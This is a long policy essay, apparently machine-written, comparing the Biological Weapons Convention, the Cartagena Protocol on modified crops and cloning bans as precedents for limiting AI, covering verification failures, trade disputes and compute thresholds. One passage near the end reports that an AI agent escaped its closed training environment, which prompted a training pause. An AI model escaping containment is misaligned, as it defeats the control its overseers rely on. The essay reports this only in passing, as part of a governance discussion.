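Article I of the treaty bars members from developing, making or keeping germs or toxins unless a peaceful purpose, such as making vaccines, justifies both the type and the quantity. It also bars them from having weapons or equipment designed to spread germs or toxins in war.

The drafters did not list forbidden germs, so nobody can get round the treaty by inventing a new one. They finished just before biologists learned to splice genes from different species. Members have never had to amend Article I, and have instead confirmed at successive review conferences that it covers genetic engineering and artificially created organisms.

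The drawback is that inspectors can identify equipment much more easily than purpose. *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, which contains Nixon's orders, confined American research to defence but still allowed scientists to study whatever offensive aspects of germs they needed to understand to defend against them. Two laboratories could therefore do the same experiment, one lawfully and the other in breach of the treaty.

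Civilian industry makes the problem worse. James Lewis, a technology policy specialist at the Center for European Policy Analysis, recalls that earlier efforts at control even considered restricting breweries, because brewing equipment can also produce biological weapons.

### How members are supposed to watch one another

Members are mostly responsible for carrying out the treaty themselves. Each must take legal measures to stop anyone on its territory from making biological weapons. Members review the treaty about every five years. A member that suspects another of breaking it can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council.

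Since 1987 members of the biological weapons treaty have also agreed to report every April on their defence programmes, vaccine factories, important laboratories and outbreaks of disease. Nobody checks these reports, and for most of the scheme's history fewer than half the members sent one. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, counted only three full-time staff in the office that supports the treaty. Inspectors under the chemical weapons treaty can arrive at 12 hours' notice if one member accuses another.

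The first complaint to the Security Council under the treaty came in October 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. Russia asked for a commission of inquiry, but only China voted with it. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten Council members abstained. In October 2026 a Russian diplomat told a UN committee that Moscow was still waiting for American answers, according to *МИД* (2026), a report by the Russian state broadcaster RT.

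The UN secretary-general can separately send experts to investigate an alleged attack with biological weapons, but not to investigate whether a country is secretly making them. Even this limited power is in dispute. Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026) reports that Russia and 17 other countries have asked him to review how it works.

### The Soviet breach

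The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official documents, along with the United States and Britain. In 1973, a year after signing, it set up Biopreparat, a biological weapons organisation that posed as a civilian enterprise. Wasil and colleagues write that Biopreparat employed more than 50,000 people, ran until 1991 and prepared some of its weapons for intercontinental missiles.

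Outsiders got their first strong clue in April 1979, when anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States asked for an explanation in March 1980, during the treaty's first review conference, but it had no right to visit the city, and the Soviet Union could have vetoed any investigation by the Security Council. American experts disagreed about the outbreak for years, and Meselson was among those who found the meat explanation plausible.

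In 1992, Meselson took a team to Sverdlovsk to find out where the victims had been when they fell ill. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. A few weeks of research on site settled a question that had been argued from a distance for more than a decade. But the team got in only because the Soviet government, which had hidden the accident, had collapsed.

Two defectors revealed the size of the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a Biopreparat institute, fled to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, the organisation's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992. Alibek later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's renunciation and had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he visited former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation and found no sign of cheating. If Alibek's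 account is right, the lack of inspections hid Soviet cheating and also let those involved believe that they were only keeping up with the Americans.

President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and ordered an end to it. That September Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to visit one another's sites. The visits began with civilian facilities in Russia, and the Russians then asked for equal access to Western ones, including those of drug companies. The two sides could not agree on terms for visits to military laboratories, and the arrangement had lapsed by the mid-1990s. Western inspectors never got into Russia's main military sites.

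Russia would not open those laboratories, although conditions for inspection have seldom been better. It had admitted breaking the ban, wanted Western money and was on friendly terms with its former enemies.

### Why the United States rejected inspections in 2001

In 1991 the treaty's members asked a group of experts whether verification was technically possible. The experts were cautiously positive, and in 1995 a separate body, the Ad Hoc Group, began to negotiate a binding protocol. By 2001 it had a nearly complete draft. The draft would have required members to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept some visits to them and allow an investigation if another member accused them of cheating. A new international organisation would have done the checking.

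In July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the group that his government could not support the draft. Wasil and colleagues quote his argument that a cheat could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". The United States also feared that inspectors would learn its biotechnology companies' commercial secrets and expose weaknesses in its defences against biological weapons.

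Inspections could be both too weak and too intrusive, because honest companies would have had to admit inspectors while a cheat moved his work elsewhere. The United States could reasonably expect inspections to burden its companies and reveal little. The draft's defenders, who included most of America's allies, thought that a cheat who had to file declarations and receive inspectors would have to keep more lies consistent and would have more chances to make a mistake, though they never promised that detection would be certain.

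Mahley's objection was serious, but his government had other motives too. The new Bush administration disliked arms control treaties in general, and in December 2001 it gave notice that it would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. That September, the *New York Times* had revealed that American agencies were running secret biological defence projects, some of which copied parts of foreign weapons. The projects may well have been lawful, because the Biological Weapons Convention's prohibitions depend on the purpose of the work. But the United States had left them out of its annual reports and would have had trouble explaining them to an inspector.

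The Ad Hoc Group had to stop because it worked by consensus. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the treaty's meetings for two decades, notes in *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (CBW Events, 2025) that without this rule the group could have continued, as a number of delegates wanted. The other states could then have adopted a protocol among themselves, but it would not have covered the world's largest biotechnology industry.

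### The talks from 2022 to 2026

Members did not seriously return to verification until December 2022, when a review conference set up a working group. The group's task is to develop measures to strengthen the treaty, "including possible legally-binding measures", according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). Russia had invaded Ukraine that February, and the Security Council had voted down a Russian complaint only weeks before the group was set up. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the conference, later said it had broken a 21-year deadlock.

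Progress since then has been slow. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* describes a schedule of 60 working days. When the seventh session closed in December 2025, delegates had just reached page 21 of a 29-page draft. CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Russian delegation suggested this was only a "first reading", and that the chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, firmly rejected the suggestion.

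By late August, delegates had agreed to 93.5% of the text, some of it only informally. Even the formal agreement is provisional, because any delegate can withdraw their agreement to the parts if they can't all accept the whole document.

The draft does not provide for inspectors. It would set up the new bodies for scientific advice and technical aid, and leave verification to another working group. Delegates have struggled even to decide what that group should discuss. The United States questioned the words "legally-binding", and India wanted any verification to apply equally to everyone. A United Nations transcript records a compromise, drawn from Article I, under which the group would discuss prohibited activities, agents and their quantities, and equipment. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that members still disagree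 most about export controls.

The disputes don't always follow the usual alliances. Iran and Russia have objected most often, but in August the United States was the only country to oppose a compromise on how to choose scientific experts. American and Iranian delegates both asked for more time to consider another proposal.

The group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, reminded delegates that the treaty still has no permanent scientific body and no way to verify compliance. If the delegates agree on recommendations, a review conference in 2027 will consider them. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) quotes Bencini's warning that without agreement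 "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie has heard individual delegates quietly suggest moving to a different forum, and he thinks the Geneva Protocol of 1925 would be the obvious choice.

### Whether the treaty failed

Prior (2026), in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, argues that the treaty is weaker than it sounds because no independent body can inspect any state. The obvious evidence is that the Soviet Union, one of the two states the treaty most needed to restrain, ran a biological weapons programme in violation of it for nearly twenty years and faced no penalty when other states found out.

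In 2024 the US State Department judged that Russia and North Korea, both members of the treaty banning biological weapons, still had offensive programmes. The accusation is unproven and both countries deny it, but without inspections nobody can confirm their denials.

Guthrie disagrees. He accepts that the treaty has no institutions or formal verification, but gives it a major share of the credit for biological weapons not spreading as many commentators feared. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that Guterres also believes the treaty "has helped prevent this horror".

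Few states are known to have biological weapons, but the treaty may not be the reason. Lewis thinks the weapons are easy to make but hard to use, because they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker. If he is right, most governments would have left them alone without a treaty, much as they left human cloning alone. But low demand can't be the whole explanation, because the Soviet Union, one of the best-armed states in the world, wanted the weapons enough to put tens of thousands of people to work on them.

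American behaviour in the 1980s is better evidence that the treaty had an effect. The Reagan administration publicly accused the Soviet Union of cheating, and it could have left the treaty at three months' notice. It spent more on biological defence but did not go back to making biological weapons. In 1987 it resumed making chemical weapons, which no treaty yet banned countries from possessing. The comparison isn't perfect, because the army had more use for chemical weapons, but it suggests that the treaty restrained the United States even when it believed the Soviet Union was breaking it.

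The Soviet decision to cheat in secret is harder to interpret. Defenders of the taboo can argue that Soviet leaders hid the programme because they knew the world would condemn it. But secrecy also suited them because an open programme might have provoked the United States into restarting its own. On that reading, the treaty benefited the Soviet Union by keeping the United States without biological weapons while the Soviet programme continued.

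Russia's recent conduct is further evidence of the taboo. In 2022 it accused the United States of violating the treaty, and did not claim that it needed biological weapons itself. Each government accuses the other of breaking the rule, but neither disputes the rule. Public acceptance of the rule falls far short of compliance, but it has some value because a government that must lie about a weapon cannot openly threaten anyone with it or sell it to allies.

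The treaty probably did little to restrain the Soviet Union, which Yeltsin later admitted had broken it, but it probably restrained other countries somewhat. It may also have been the only treaty the Soviet Union would have accepted. Soviet leaders resisted inspections on their own soil until the late 1980s, so if the Americans had insisted on them in 1972, there would most likely have been no ban.

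### What Wasil and colleagues conclude for AI

Wasil and colleagues compare the treaty with other agreements on technologies with both peaceful and military uses. They blame the treaty's lack of robust verification for the failure to detect Biopreparat, and conclude that any international agreement on AI will probably need such verification. But their other cases suggest that inspectors alone aren't enough.

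| Agreement | Means of checking | What went wrong | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | International inspectors | Iran hid a nuclear programme, which an opposition group exposed in 2002 | Inspections, sanctions and a 2015 deal, which the United States left in 2018 |
| New START (American and Russian nuclear arms) | Inspections, satellites and exchange of data | Russia halted inspections in 2022 | Russia suspended its participation but said it would keep to the limits on warheads |
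| Chemical Weapons Convention | International inspectors, some at short notice | Syria went on using chemical weapons after joining in 2013 | Syria lost its rights in the treaty's organisation, and Russia protected it at the Security Council |
| Biological Weapons Convention | None | The Soviet Union ran a secret programme from 1973 to 1991 | Defectors exposed it |

In Iran, as in the Soviet Union, people with inside knowledge exposed the programme before any inspector did. But in Iran, inspectors could then visit and confirm the story, and the Security Council could impose sanctions because of what they found. An agreement on AI would presumably need to protect whistleblowers as well as monitor computing.

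Wasil and colleagues also expect governments to accept intrusive inspections only in proportion to the danger they see. AI companies guard their models and methods at least as closely as drug companies do, so the American objections of 2001 would come up again. The same researchers suggest that the United States and China could borrow from the START treaties, under which two rivals inspected each other. Such an agreement would not need consensus among 189 members, but the visits between Russia, the United States and Britain broke down even though only three countries were involved.

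They are less convincing when they write that the biological treaty has struggled to keep up with new science. Its institutions have struggled, but its central rule has needed no amendment in half a century. A rule against building AI for a forbidden purpose might last as long, but it would be just as hard to check. Lewis prefers measurable limits, such as those on the range and payload of missiles, but thinks nobody understands AI well enough yet to choose limits that would last. He considers an AI treaty premature and would rather amend existing agreements, such as the biological one.

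Wasil and colleagues give less attention to the fact that Nixon could accept an unverified promise because the United States would still have had its nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union cheated. A government that expected advanced AI to decide the balance of power would have no such fallback, and would need to detect violations before a cheating rival gained a decisive lead.

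## Whether limits survive large commercial interests: genetically modified crops

Nobody was selling cloned babies when governments banned them, but genetically modified crops were already a large business when governments negotiated a treaty about them. By 1999, modified varieties were planted in about half of America's soya fields. Farmers wanted the seed, so low demand can't explain any limit that governments agreed on. The treaty, the Cartagena Protocol, limited the trade by giving importing countries the right to refuse modified crops.

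### The breakdown in Cartagena

The Protocol supplements the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty on protecting nature. In 1995 the Convention's members agreed to negotiate rules for moving "living modified organisms" across borders. The term covers seeds, fish, microbes and whole grain, but not dead products such as flour. After five rounds of talks, delegates from 138 countries met in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999 to finish the text.

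Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *6th Session of the Open-ended Ad Hoc Working Group on Biosafety* (1999) describes how governments split into blocs that had little to do with the Cold War. China was in a bloc with most developing countries, according to the campaign group GRAIN, and the United States was in one with five other farm exporters. Central and Eastern European countries formed a smaller group.

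| Group | Members | Main aims | What it got in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miami Group | Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, United States, Uruguay | Free movement of grain; no new excuse for trade barriers | A lighter procedure for grain |
| Like-Minded Group | Most developing countries, including China | Prior consent for all living modified organisms; rules on liability | Prior consent for seeds; a promise of talks on liability |
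| European Union | Its 15 members at the time | A right to refuse under scientific uncertainty | That right, for both seeds and grain |
| Compromise Group | Japan, Mexico, Norway, South Korea, Switzerland | A middle course | Much of the middle course |

On the last night Germany, speaking for the European Union, offered a package. It would have removed an article that many delegates thought put trade agreements above the Protocol. In return, the Europeans would have given up the paragraph that let importers refuse a shipment without full scientific certainty. The package would also have left the treatment of grain to a later meeting. The other groups accepted it with an amendment, but the Miami Group refused, and the talks broke up at about 5:30 in the morning. GRAIN's *Sprouting up* quotes the complaint of Tewolde Egziabher, an Ethiopian delegate: "All agreed, all compromised, but for one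 small group of countries."

The United States had never joined the parent convention, so it could negotiate but not vote. Third World Network, a campaign group that favours strict rules on modified organisms, thought this was why the United States had found allies who could vote and had let Canada speak for the group.

### Agreement in Montreal

Over the following year the exporters' position got worse. European shoppers were turning against modified food, and in June 1999 several European governments said they would block new approvals. At the end of the year, ministers at the World Trade Organization (WTO) failed to set up a working group on biotechnology. Some delegates had feared that such a group would take over the subject. If the exporters had rejected a treaty again, they would probably have faced closed markets with no agreed procedure for opening them.

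Juan Mayr, the Colombian environment minister who chaired the talks, also changed their format. He put two spokespeople from each bloc at a round table and drew coloured stuffed animals from a bag to decide who spoke first. Delegates adopted the Protocol in Montreal at 4:50 a.m. on 29 January 2000. Many of them credited Mayr with the result, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Resumed Session of the Extraordinary Meeting of the Conference of the Parties* (2000).

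The delegates' last dispute was over the documents that accompany grain shipments. Importers wanted these to identify the modified varieties on board. Exporters mix grain from thousands of farms and didn't want to pay to keep it separate. The delegates settled on a statement that the cargo "may contain" modified organisms and put off the details for two years. Separating grain would cost money immediately, while governments could keep interpreting the wording on precaution as they liked. Even so, some delegates were surprised to be arguing about paperwork after they had settled the larger question of precaution.

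The exporters got a worse text on precaution than the offer they had turned down. The right to refuse imports under uncertainty, which the Europeans had been willing to drop, now appeared twice. But the exporters had secured special treatment for grain, which was most of their trade. Chee, in *Delayed, but better, Biosafety Protocol*, calls the collapse in Cartagena "a blessing in disguise" because public concern grew in the meantime.

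### How the Protocol treats a shipment

Suppose a Brazilian company wants to sell insect-resistant maize seed in Ghana, and both countries belong to the Protocol. Farmers will plant the seed, so the treaty requires its full procedure, called advance informed agreement.

1. Before the first shipment, the company or the Brazilian government notifies Ghana in writing. The notice describes the plant, the inserted gene, the technique, the quantity, the intended use and the seed's legal status in Brazil, and it includes an existing risk assessment.
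2. Ghana has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and say whether it will decide under its own law or the Protocol's procedure.
3. Ghana makes sure that somebody assesses the risks, such as harm to other insects or the spread of the gene to local maize. It can require the company to do this work and pay for it.
4. Within 270 days of receiving the notice, Ghana approves the seed, prohibits it, asks for more information or extends the deadline. It must give reasons for anything except unconditional approval.

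Ghana's silence never counts as consent. Ghana may refuse the seed to avoid or reduce possible harm even if the science is uncertain. It can change its decision later in light of new evidence, and the company can ask it to reconsider if the evidence changes in the company's favour. Once Ghana has approved the seed, the procedure doesn't automatically apply to later shipments.

If the company ships the same maize as chicken feed, it doesn't have to notify Ghana directly. Brazil has already reported its approval of the crop to the Biosafety Clearing-House, a public database, and Ghana can use its own law to decide whether to let the grain in. A developing country without such a law can announce that it will decide after a risk assessment, again within 270 days. Under the Convention on Biological Diversity's *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, an importer's silence about such shipments means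 neither consent nor refusal unless the importer has specified otherwise. This lighter procedure is meant for maize that will be eaten, but the kernels are also seeds, and a farmer who buys some may plant them.

The Protocol also leaves out medicines for people that other international agreements or organisations cover, and its consent procedure does not apply to organisms in transit or in closed laboratories.

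### Three statements about trade law

WTO rules allow a country to restrict food or plants for safety reasons, but the restriction must normally be based on a risk assessment. A government that blocked modified maize under the Protocol might therefore face a complaint at the WTO. The Miami Group wanted the Protocol to say that existing agreements came first, but most other delegates refused.

Mayr's negotiators moved the problem to the preamble and borrowed wording from a 1998 treaty on hazardous chemicals. The preamble says that trade and environmental agreements should support each other, and that the Protocol doesn't change any state's rights and obligations under existing agreements. It adds that this last point is not intended to "subordinate" the Protocol to those agreements.

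An exporter can rely on the second statement and an importer on the third, and the preamble doesn't rank them. The UN's cloning declaration was also deliberately ambiguous, but its unclear words were in the ban itself. Negotiators in Montreal kept the ambiguity out of the treaty's operative provisions, so a customs officer can follow the rules on notices and deadlines without knowing which body of law would take priority in a dispute.

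In 2003, the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO about Europe's halt on approvals. The European Union asked the WTO panel to take the Protocol into account. The panel declined in 2006 because some WTO members, including all three complainants, had not joined the Protocol. It ruled that Europe had unduly delayed its decisions, and that six European countries had banned approved crops without a proper risk assessment. It did not decide whether modified food was safe or whether Europe could require approval.

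The exporters won the case but gained only a small market for their seed. Europe had already resumed approvals in 2004, mostly for imported feed. Since 2015, EU law has let each member state ban the planting of modified crops even after the EU has approved them, and more than half have done so.

### Who joined, and who pays for damage

Uruguay is the only member of the Miami Group among the Protocol's 173 parties. The United States can't join unless it first joins the parent convention. But exporters outside the Protocol must still obey the laws of the countries they sell to, so importing countries can block American seed even though the United States hasn't joined. Absent states therefore weaken the Protocol much less than they would weaken a disarmament treaty.

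The negotiators in Montreal had put off deciding who should pay if a modified organism caused damage. They hoped to settle this within four years of the parties' first meeting in 2004, but needed more than six. The supplementary protocol they adopted in October 2010 covers damage to biodiversity. A government must require whoever controls the organism to assess the damage and take reasonable steps to repair it, and can do the work itself and charge them for it. Many developing countries had wanted international rules on compensation, but the text leaves lawsuits largely to national law. The protocol needed only forty ratifications but did not come into force until March 2018.

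### Whether it protected importers' choice

The best evidence that importers can make their choices stick comes from China, which joined the Protocol in 2005. From late 2013 China turned away more than a million tonnes of American maize because some of it contained a modified variety, made by the Swiss company Syngenta, that China had not yet approved. The variety was legal in the United States. American farmers sued Syngenta for selling it before China was ready to accept it, and the company agreed to pay $1.51 billion. (By then it belonged to a Chinese state company.)

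China acted under its own regulations, and a country that large hardly needs a treaty to refuse a shipment. The Protocol should matter more to small countries. Even a poor country could refuse without it, as Zambia did in 2002, before the Protocol took effect, when it rejected modified maize that the United States had sent as food aid during a hunger crisis. But Zambia faced heavy criticism, and a country that refuses today can at least cite a procedure that most of the world has accepted. Many governments also had no biosafety law before the Protocol, and the United Nations helped more than a hundred of them draft one.

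Mexico, a party to the Protocol, banned modified maize in tortillas and dough in 2023. The United States challenged the ban under the North American trade agreement, and in December 2024 a panel found that Mexico had not based it on a proper risk assessment. Mexico withdrew the measure, then amended its constitution to forbid planting modified maize. An importer can evidently lose a trade dispute if it lacks a proper risk assessment, even though the Protocol allows for scientific uncertainty.

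### Whether it delayed useful crops

Critics of the Protocol think that this choice has seriously harmed poor countries. Robert Paarlberg, an American political scientist, argued in his 2008 book *Starved for Science* that European governments, aid agencies and campaigners had persuaded Africans to copy rules that suited rich countries with plenty of food. In 2007 South Africa was still the only African country growing modified crops commercially.

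Delays in approving modified crops can do great harm. Caterpillars destroy much of Nigeria's cowpea crop, an important source of protein, and scientists developed a modified cowpea that resists them. Justus Wesseler, an agricultural economist at Wageningen University, and his colleagues estimated very roughly in 2017 that each year's delay in approving it would cost Nigeria $33–46 million and lead to between 100 and 3,000 deaths. Nigeria approved the crop in 2019. Kenya banned imports of modified food in 2012, partly because of a rat study that the journal soon retracted, and lifted the ban only in 2022, during a severe drought.

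The feared harm from eating modified crops has not appeared, which strengthens the critics' case. In 2016 the American national academies found no evidence that the modified foods then on sale were riskier to eat than ordinary ones.

It is harder to show that the Protocol caused the delays. India stopped the release of an insect-resistant aubergine in 2010, while Bangladesh approved the same kind of plant in 2013. Both countries were parties to the Protocol, so their own politics must explain the difference. Golden Rice, which scientists modified to supply vitamin A, is the critics' most famous example. Regulation and protest delayed it for years, but so did technical problems. The first version supplied too little vitamin A, and a later one gave poor yields. The Philippines approved it in 2021, but a court there revoked the permit in 2024.

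The critics are probably right that the Protocol encouraged caution, because it requires a risk assessment before planting but no estimate of the harm a delay would cause. Officials will be blamed if they approve a harmful crop, but nobody can name the people who went hungry because a useful one came late. Still, governments could approve the crops they wanted, as Brazil, India and South Africa did.

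The Protocol did not stop the technology, and was not meant to. Farmers planted about 44 million hectares of modified crops in 2000 and more than 200 million in 2023. The Convention on Biological Diversity describes the treaty as a way to get the greatest benefit from biotechnology while keeping the risks low.

### Organisms that cross borders by themselves

A country can refuse a shipment of modified crops, but it can't stop modified mosquitoes from flying across its border. Normally an animal passes a given copy of a gene to about half its offspring. A gene drive is a piece of DNA that nearly all of them inherit, so a few modified insects could spread a gene through a whole wild population. Scientists hope to use gene drives to suppress the mosquitoes that carry malaria. If one country released mosquitoes with a gene drive, they would probably spread to its neighbours. The Protocol would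 require that country to warn and consult its neighbours, but they couldn't veto the release.

Campaigners have asked for a moratorium on releases, but governments have not agreed to one. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Four Steps Forward, One Leap Back on Global Governance of Synthetic Biology* reports that in 2016 the Convention's members warned of the risks of gene drives but dissolved the expert group expected to write risk assessment guidelines for synthetic biology. (Synthetic biology is a loose term for newer and more ambitious kinds of genetic engineering.) A new group later drafted guidance on gene drives. Global Issues' *Biodiversity Meet Suggests New Guidelines on Synthetic Biology Amid Persisting Questions* (2024) reports that modified mosquitoes dominated the discussion when scientific advisers met in Nairobi that May. The Protocol's parties welcomed the guidance in October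 2024. Its use is voluntary, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Risk assessment and risk management* (2024).

Delegates have struggled to agree on further guidance. *Discussions on risk assessment of living modified organisms stuck in a loop* (Lim, 2025) describes how a small minority led by Panama blocked progress. The draft in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Risk assessment and risk management of living modified organisms* (2025) allowed at most two new documents, on topics such as modified fish, algae or microbes, and delegates had not agreed even to that.

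The argument over synthetic biology was much the same. In 2022 governments agreed to one round of monitoring new developments, with no promise of another. *CBD*, a report by Sirinathsinghji and Lim (2026) for Third World Network, describes a further meeting of advisers in Nairobi in July and August 2026. Egypt, South Africa, the European Union and others supported a new expert group, which might have examined the use of artificial intelligence in biology. Argentina, Panama and Zimbabwe opposed it, and Australia and New Zealand had proposed ending the process. Argentina and Australia never joined the Protocol, but they belong to the parent convention, where they can help to delay new rules. The conference in Yerevan that October adopted decisions on synthetic biology and risk assessment, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway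 to accelerate global action for nature* (2026).

### Modified crops as a warning for AI

*Genetically Modified Organisms: A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance* opens with a description that would fit either genetically modified crops or AI. American companies, helped by public research money, bring a long-awaited invention to market. Most scientists and officials think it is safe, but some commentators warn that careless or malicious use could cause a global catastrophe.

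People who fear too much regulation can take the history of modified crops as a warning about public distrust. Companies sold Europeans a product that mainly benefited farmers and seed firms, and once shoppers turned against it, assurances from scientists did little to change their minds. If the public came to distrust AI in the same way, useful systems might reach poor countries late, just as the modified cowpea was late to reach Nigeria.

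Regulation need not have that effect. Australia was in the Miami Group and never joined the Protocol, yet it requires a licence before anyone releases a modified crop, and its farmers grow modified cotton and canola. IDM's *Australia has led the way regulating gene technology for over 20 years* recommends the country's gene technology regulator as a model for AI, because Australia's proposed AI rules would let developers judge for themselves whether their systems were high-risk.

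People who fear too little regulation have a different reason to worry. The Protocol lets each country decide which modified organisms to admit, which works tolerably well for maize because a bad decision would mostly harm the country that made it. But if an AI system could cause the planet-wide catastrophe that some people fear, it would also harm countries that had refused to admit it. Those countries would need a say in whether anyone built the system at all, and exporters of modified crops never gave importers a say in whether the crops were developed.

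## Whether artificial intelligence has the features that made these limits possible

In 2024 Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, used four criteria to compare genetic engineering, nuclear technology, the internet and encryption as models for governing AI. He chose these technologies because influential people already wanted AI governance to borrow from the way governments had handled them.

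| Vermeer's criterion | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatens security or safety | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Has both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Costs a great deal to enter | Yes | Less over time | No | No |
| Depends on physical things that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

AI has no column because Vermeer thinks the answers depend on the kind of AI. If it is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor, an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites might suit it. Governments could leave harmless AI largely to its developers, as they did with the internet. For AI that is dangerous but easy to build, he thinks the genetic engineering model may be more useful. Under that model, bodies that researchers trust, such as national academies,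 help them agree on norms and turn these into guidelines.

Vermeer offers encryption as a warning about the same kind of AI. American officials classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, while banks and online shops came to depend on it. Most of the restrictions ended within a few years of a critical 1996 report by the National Academies. Determined foreigners had obtained strong encryption anyway, and the weakened versions that companies made for export left security holes that lasted for decades. Vermeer concludes that governments struggle to control things that are not physical, including software and trained AI models.

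His "no" for the military uses of genetic engineering is generous, because he describes the field as it stood at the time of Asilomar and treats biological weapons as a separate subject. If we include them, genetic engineering looks much more like AI, but the record of international limits looks worse, because the Soviet Union broke the ban on these weapons on an enormous scale.

Vermeer also thought that a moratorium on AI research would probably fail without agreement about the risks. He pointed out that many people who signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause had themselves ignored it. Developers now agree more about the risks than they did then. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, asked AI companies to accept shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. They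 also said that OpenAI had temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, when an AI agent got out of its closed training environment. Their proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it.

### The features side by side

| Feature | Cloned and gene-edited babies | Biological weapons | Modified crops | AI |
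|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit forgone | Little so far | Very little | Some, though the trade continued | Enormous |
| Military value | None | Doubtful, but the Soviet Union wanted them | None | High, perhaps decisive |
| Capable actors | Several laboratories, and perhaps many clinics | Many states | Seed companies and public institutes | A few companies at the front, more behind them |
| How a breach comes to light | A birth, if anyone notices | An outbreak or a defector | A test on a cargo | Large data centres are visible, but what they run is not |
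| Physical chokepoints | Fertility clinics | Few, because ordinary industry uses similar equipment | Ports and seed suppliers | Advanced chips |
| Public aversion | Strong | Strong | Strong in Europe, weaker elsewhere | Worry, alongside heavy use |
| Speed of change | Slow for cloning, faster for editing | Slow for decades | Moderate | Very fast |
| Can a rule separate useful from forbidden? | Yes, by forbidding pregnancies | Only by purpose | Each importer decides, crop by crop | Not easily |

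AI differs most from the biotechnology cases in what people would have to give up. Clonaid never had much of a market to lose, whereas AI companies invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Maas observed that developers who held back from other technologies usually had nothing profitable to sell along the way. Governments would find it hard to hold back too. Altman and Brockman argue for limits in OpenAI's post *People must remain in control of the future*, but they accept that countries have a growing security interest in developing the most capable systems.

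Public disgust is also less likely to help limit AI. Hardly anybody wanted a clone, and modified food offered European shoppers so little that they gave up nothing by refusing it. Many people who worry about AI use it at work, so although they may want their governments to restrict it, they would notice if it disappeared.

Negotiators would also have much less time. The 14-day limit on growing embryos was 32 years old before any laboratory came close to reaching it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Progress may have quickened again. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's models have improved at text prediction about seven times faster since early 2026 than they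 did from 2022 to 2025.

Governments could permit embryo editing but forbid gene-edited babies because a scientist must take a further step, in a clinic, to get from one to the other. AI has no equally clear step. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) mentions both an AI solution to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and a spate of break-ins that people suspect AI carried out. Finding a proof and finding a flaw in a bank's software require many of the same skills, so a developer can't easily train a model to do the first well without also making it good at the second. A rule could forbid the break-ins, as criminal law already does, but states that fear the capability itself would need to limit how capable a model may become.

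### Counting operations instead of days

Negotiators of such a limit would want something as easy to count as the age of an embryo. The usual candidate is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. An inspector can estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. When the AI company Anthropic supported a Californian law on large AI developers, it called 10²⁶ operations a starting point for regulation.

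The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is already out of date. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that the company had trained most of the models it released that year with less computing power than that, including some that advanced the state of the art. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, he attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms. Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵, a tenth of the old one. McCandlish admitted that this might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes it trains its models more efficiently.

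An embryo on its fourteenth day is at the same stage of development now as when Warnock's committee chose the limit, but a model trained with 10²⁶ operations today is far more capable than one trained with the same number three years ago. According to Epoch AI, better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. States that agreed on a compute limit would therefore have to keep lowering it. Each reduction would bring in more companies and more computers to inspect, and if the treaty worked by consensus, any one member could block the reduction.

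Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to a post about OpenAI's plan on the forum LessWrong, prefers caps on computing power to limits on individual models. He argues that if companies may not train a stronger model but can continue their research, they will accumulate better, unused methods. If China then stole those methods, he expects that the Americans would abandon their limits. A cap on computing power would at least slow the experiments that produce such methods.

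### How well a model predicts text

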